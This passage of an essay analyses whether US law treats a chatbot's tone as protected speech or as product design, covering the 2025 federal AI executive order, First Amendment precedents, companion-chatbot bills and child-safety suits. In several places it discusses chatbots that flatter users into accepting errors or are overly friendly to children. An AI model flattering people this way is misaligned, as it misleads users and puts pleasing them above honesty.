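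These cases only partly support treating tone as design. A feed's design determines which posts someone sees and for how long, and a court can consider that design without reading the posts. But assessing whether a chatbot was too flattering requires reading what it wrote.

### What governments have done

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", comes closest to a rule on how AI should present information. As Barthold quotes it, the order requires the language models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

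The order could apply to framing as well as facts, since an answer can favour an ideology without being false. But the quoted requirement doesn't obviously apply to warmth or confidence, and it doesn't include a test of neutrality like the one Stray and colleagues tried to build.

Barthold thinks the order might be constitutional because it covers only the government's own AI, and a government may control its own speech. That reasoning wouldn't cover an order that applied to every chatbot. In 1969, the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to give balanced coverage, reasoning that the airwaves had limited room. In 1974, it refused to give people a right of reply in newspapers. In *Moody*, it repeated that the government can't restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder. Because a few companies run the most popular chatbots, someone could try to revive the scarcity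 argument, but the later decisions give it little support.

Even a rule limited to government purchases could affect other users, because a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it cheaper to change the default for everyone than to maintain two versions.

Other government measures deal mostly with harm to users, especially children.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it reach tone? |
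|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI that federal agencies use | Ideological slant | Framing, but probably not warmth or certainty |
| Proposals to keep minors from using companion chatbots | Chatbots that lawmakers consider too friendly | Yes |
| Proposals to ban expert advice from AI | Subjects such as law or medicine | No, only content |
| AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill | Product liability for AI systems | Only if courts count tone as design |
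| California's limits on feeds | Personalised feeds for children | No |

Lawmakers have targeted tone most directly in companion chatbots. Barthold argues that most such proposals restrict speech based on its content and would fail strict scrutiny. Supporters could answer that the proposals protect children from a manner of interaction rather than from any idea. But to enforce a rule against excessive friendliness, someone would have to read the conversation and decide whether it was too friendly.

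According to Bloomberg Government, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers limit harm to children, and a group of state attorneys general has warned companies that it will hold them responsible for knowingly harming minors. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators which chatbot features they might ban, whether or not Florida wins.

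### Why the legal label doesn't settle the question

A court might protect the invented Company A's "Great question!" and treat Company B's as design, because the legal label depends on how the words came about. The same words would still affect both companies' users in the same way, so the label can't be used to tell what a tone does to readers. Whether the greeting misleads anyone depends on what readers do with right and wrong answers.

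First Amendment protection also doesn't imply approval, because the amendment only limits what the government may do. A newspaper can have the right to print a slanted story that readers are right to criticise. A company whose chatbot flatters people into accepting errors may win in court and still owe it to its users to fix the problem. It can test for the flattery and correct it without a law requiring it to.

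Even if courts treated tone as a product feature, they would still have to make judgments that aren't purely technical. For example, a court that found a chatbot too humanlike for children would have to judge how humanlike it should be.

Judges have issued most court rulings so far before hearing evidence, so those rulings don't establish whether tone caused harm. At trial, the plaintiff would have to show that the manner of the answers, and not only their content, contributed to the harm. Higher trust ratings alone would not prove that.
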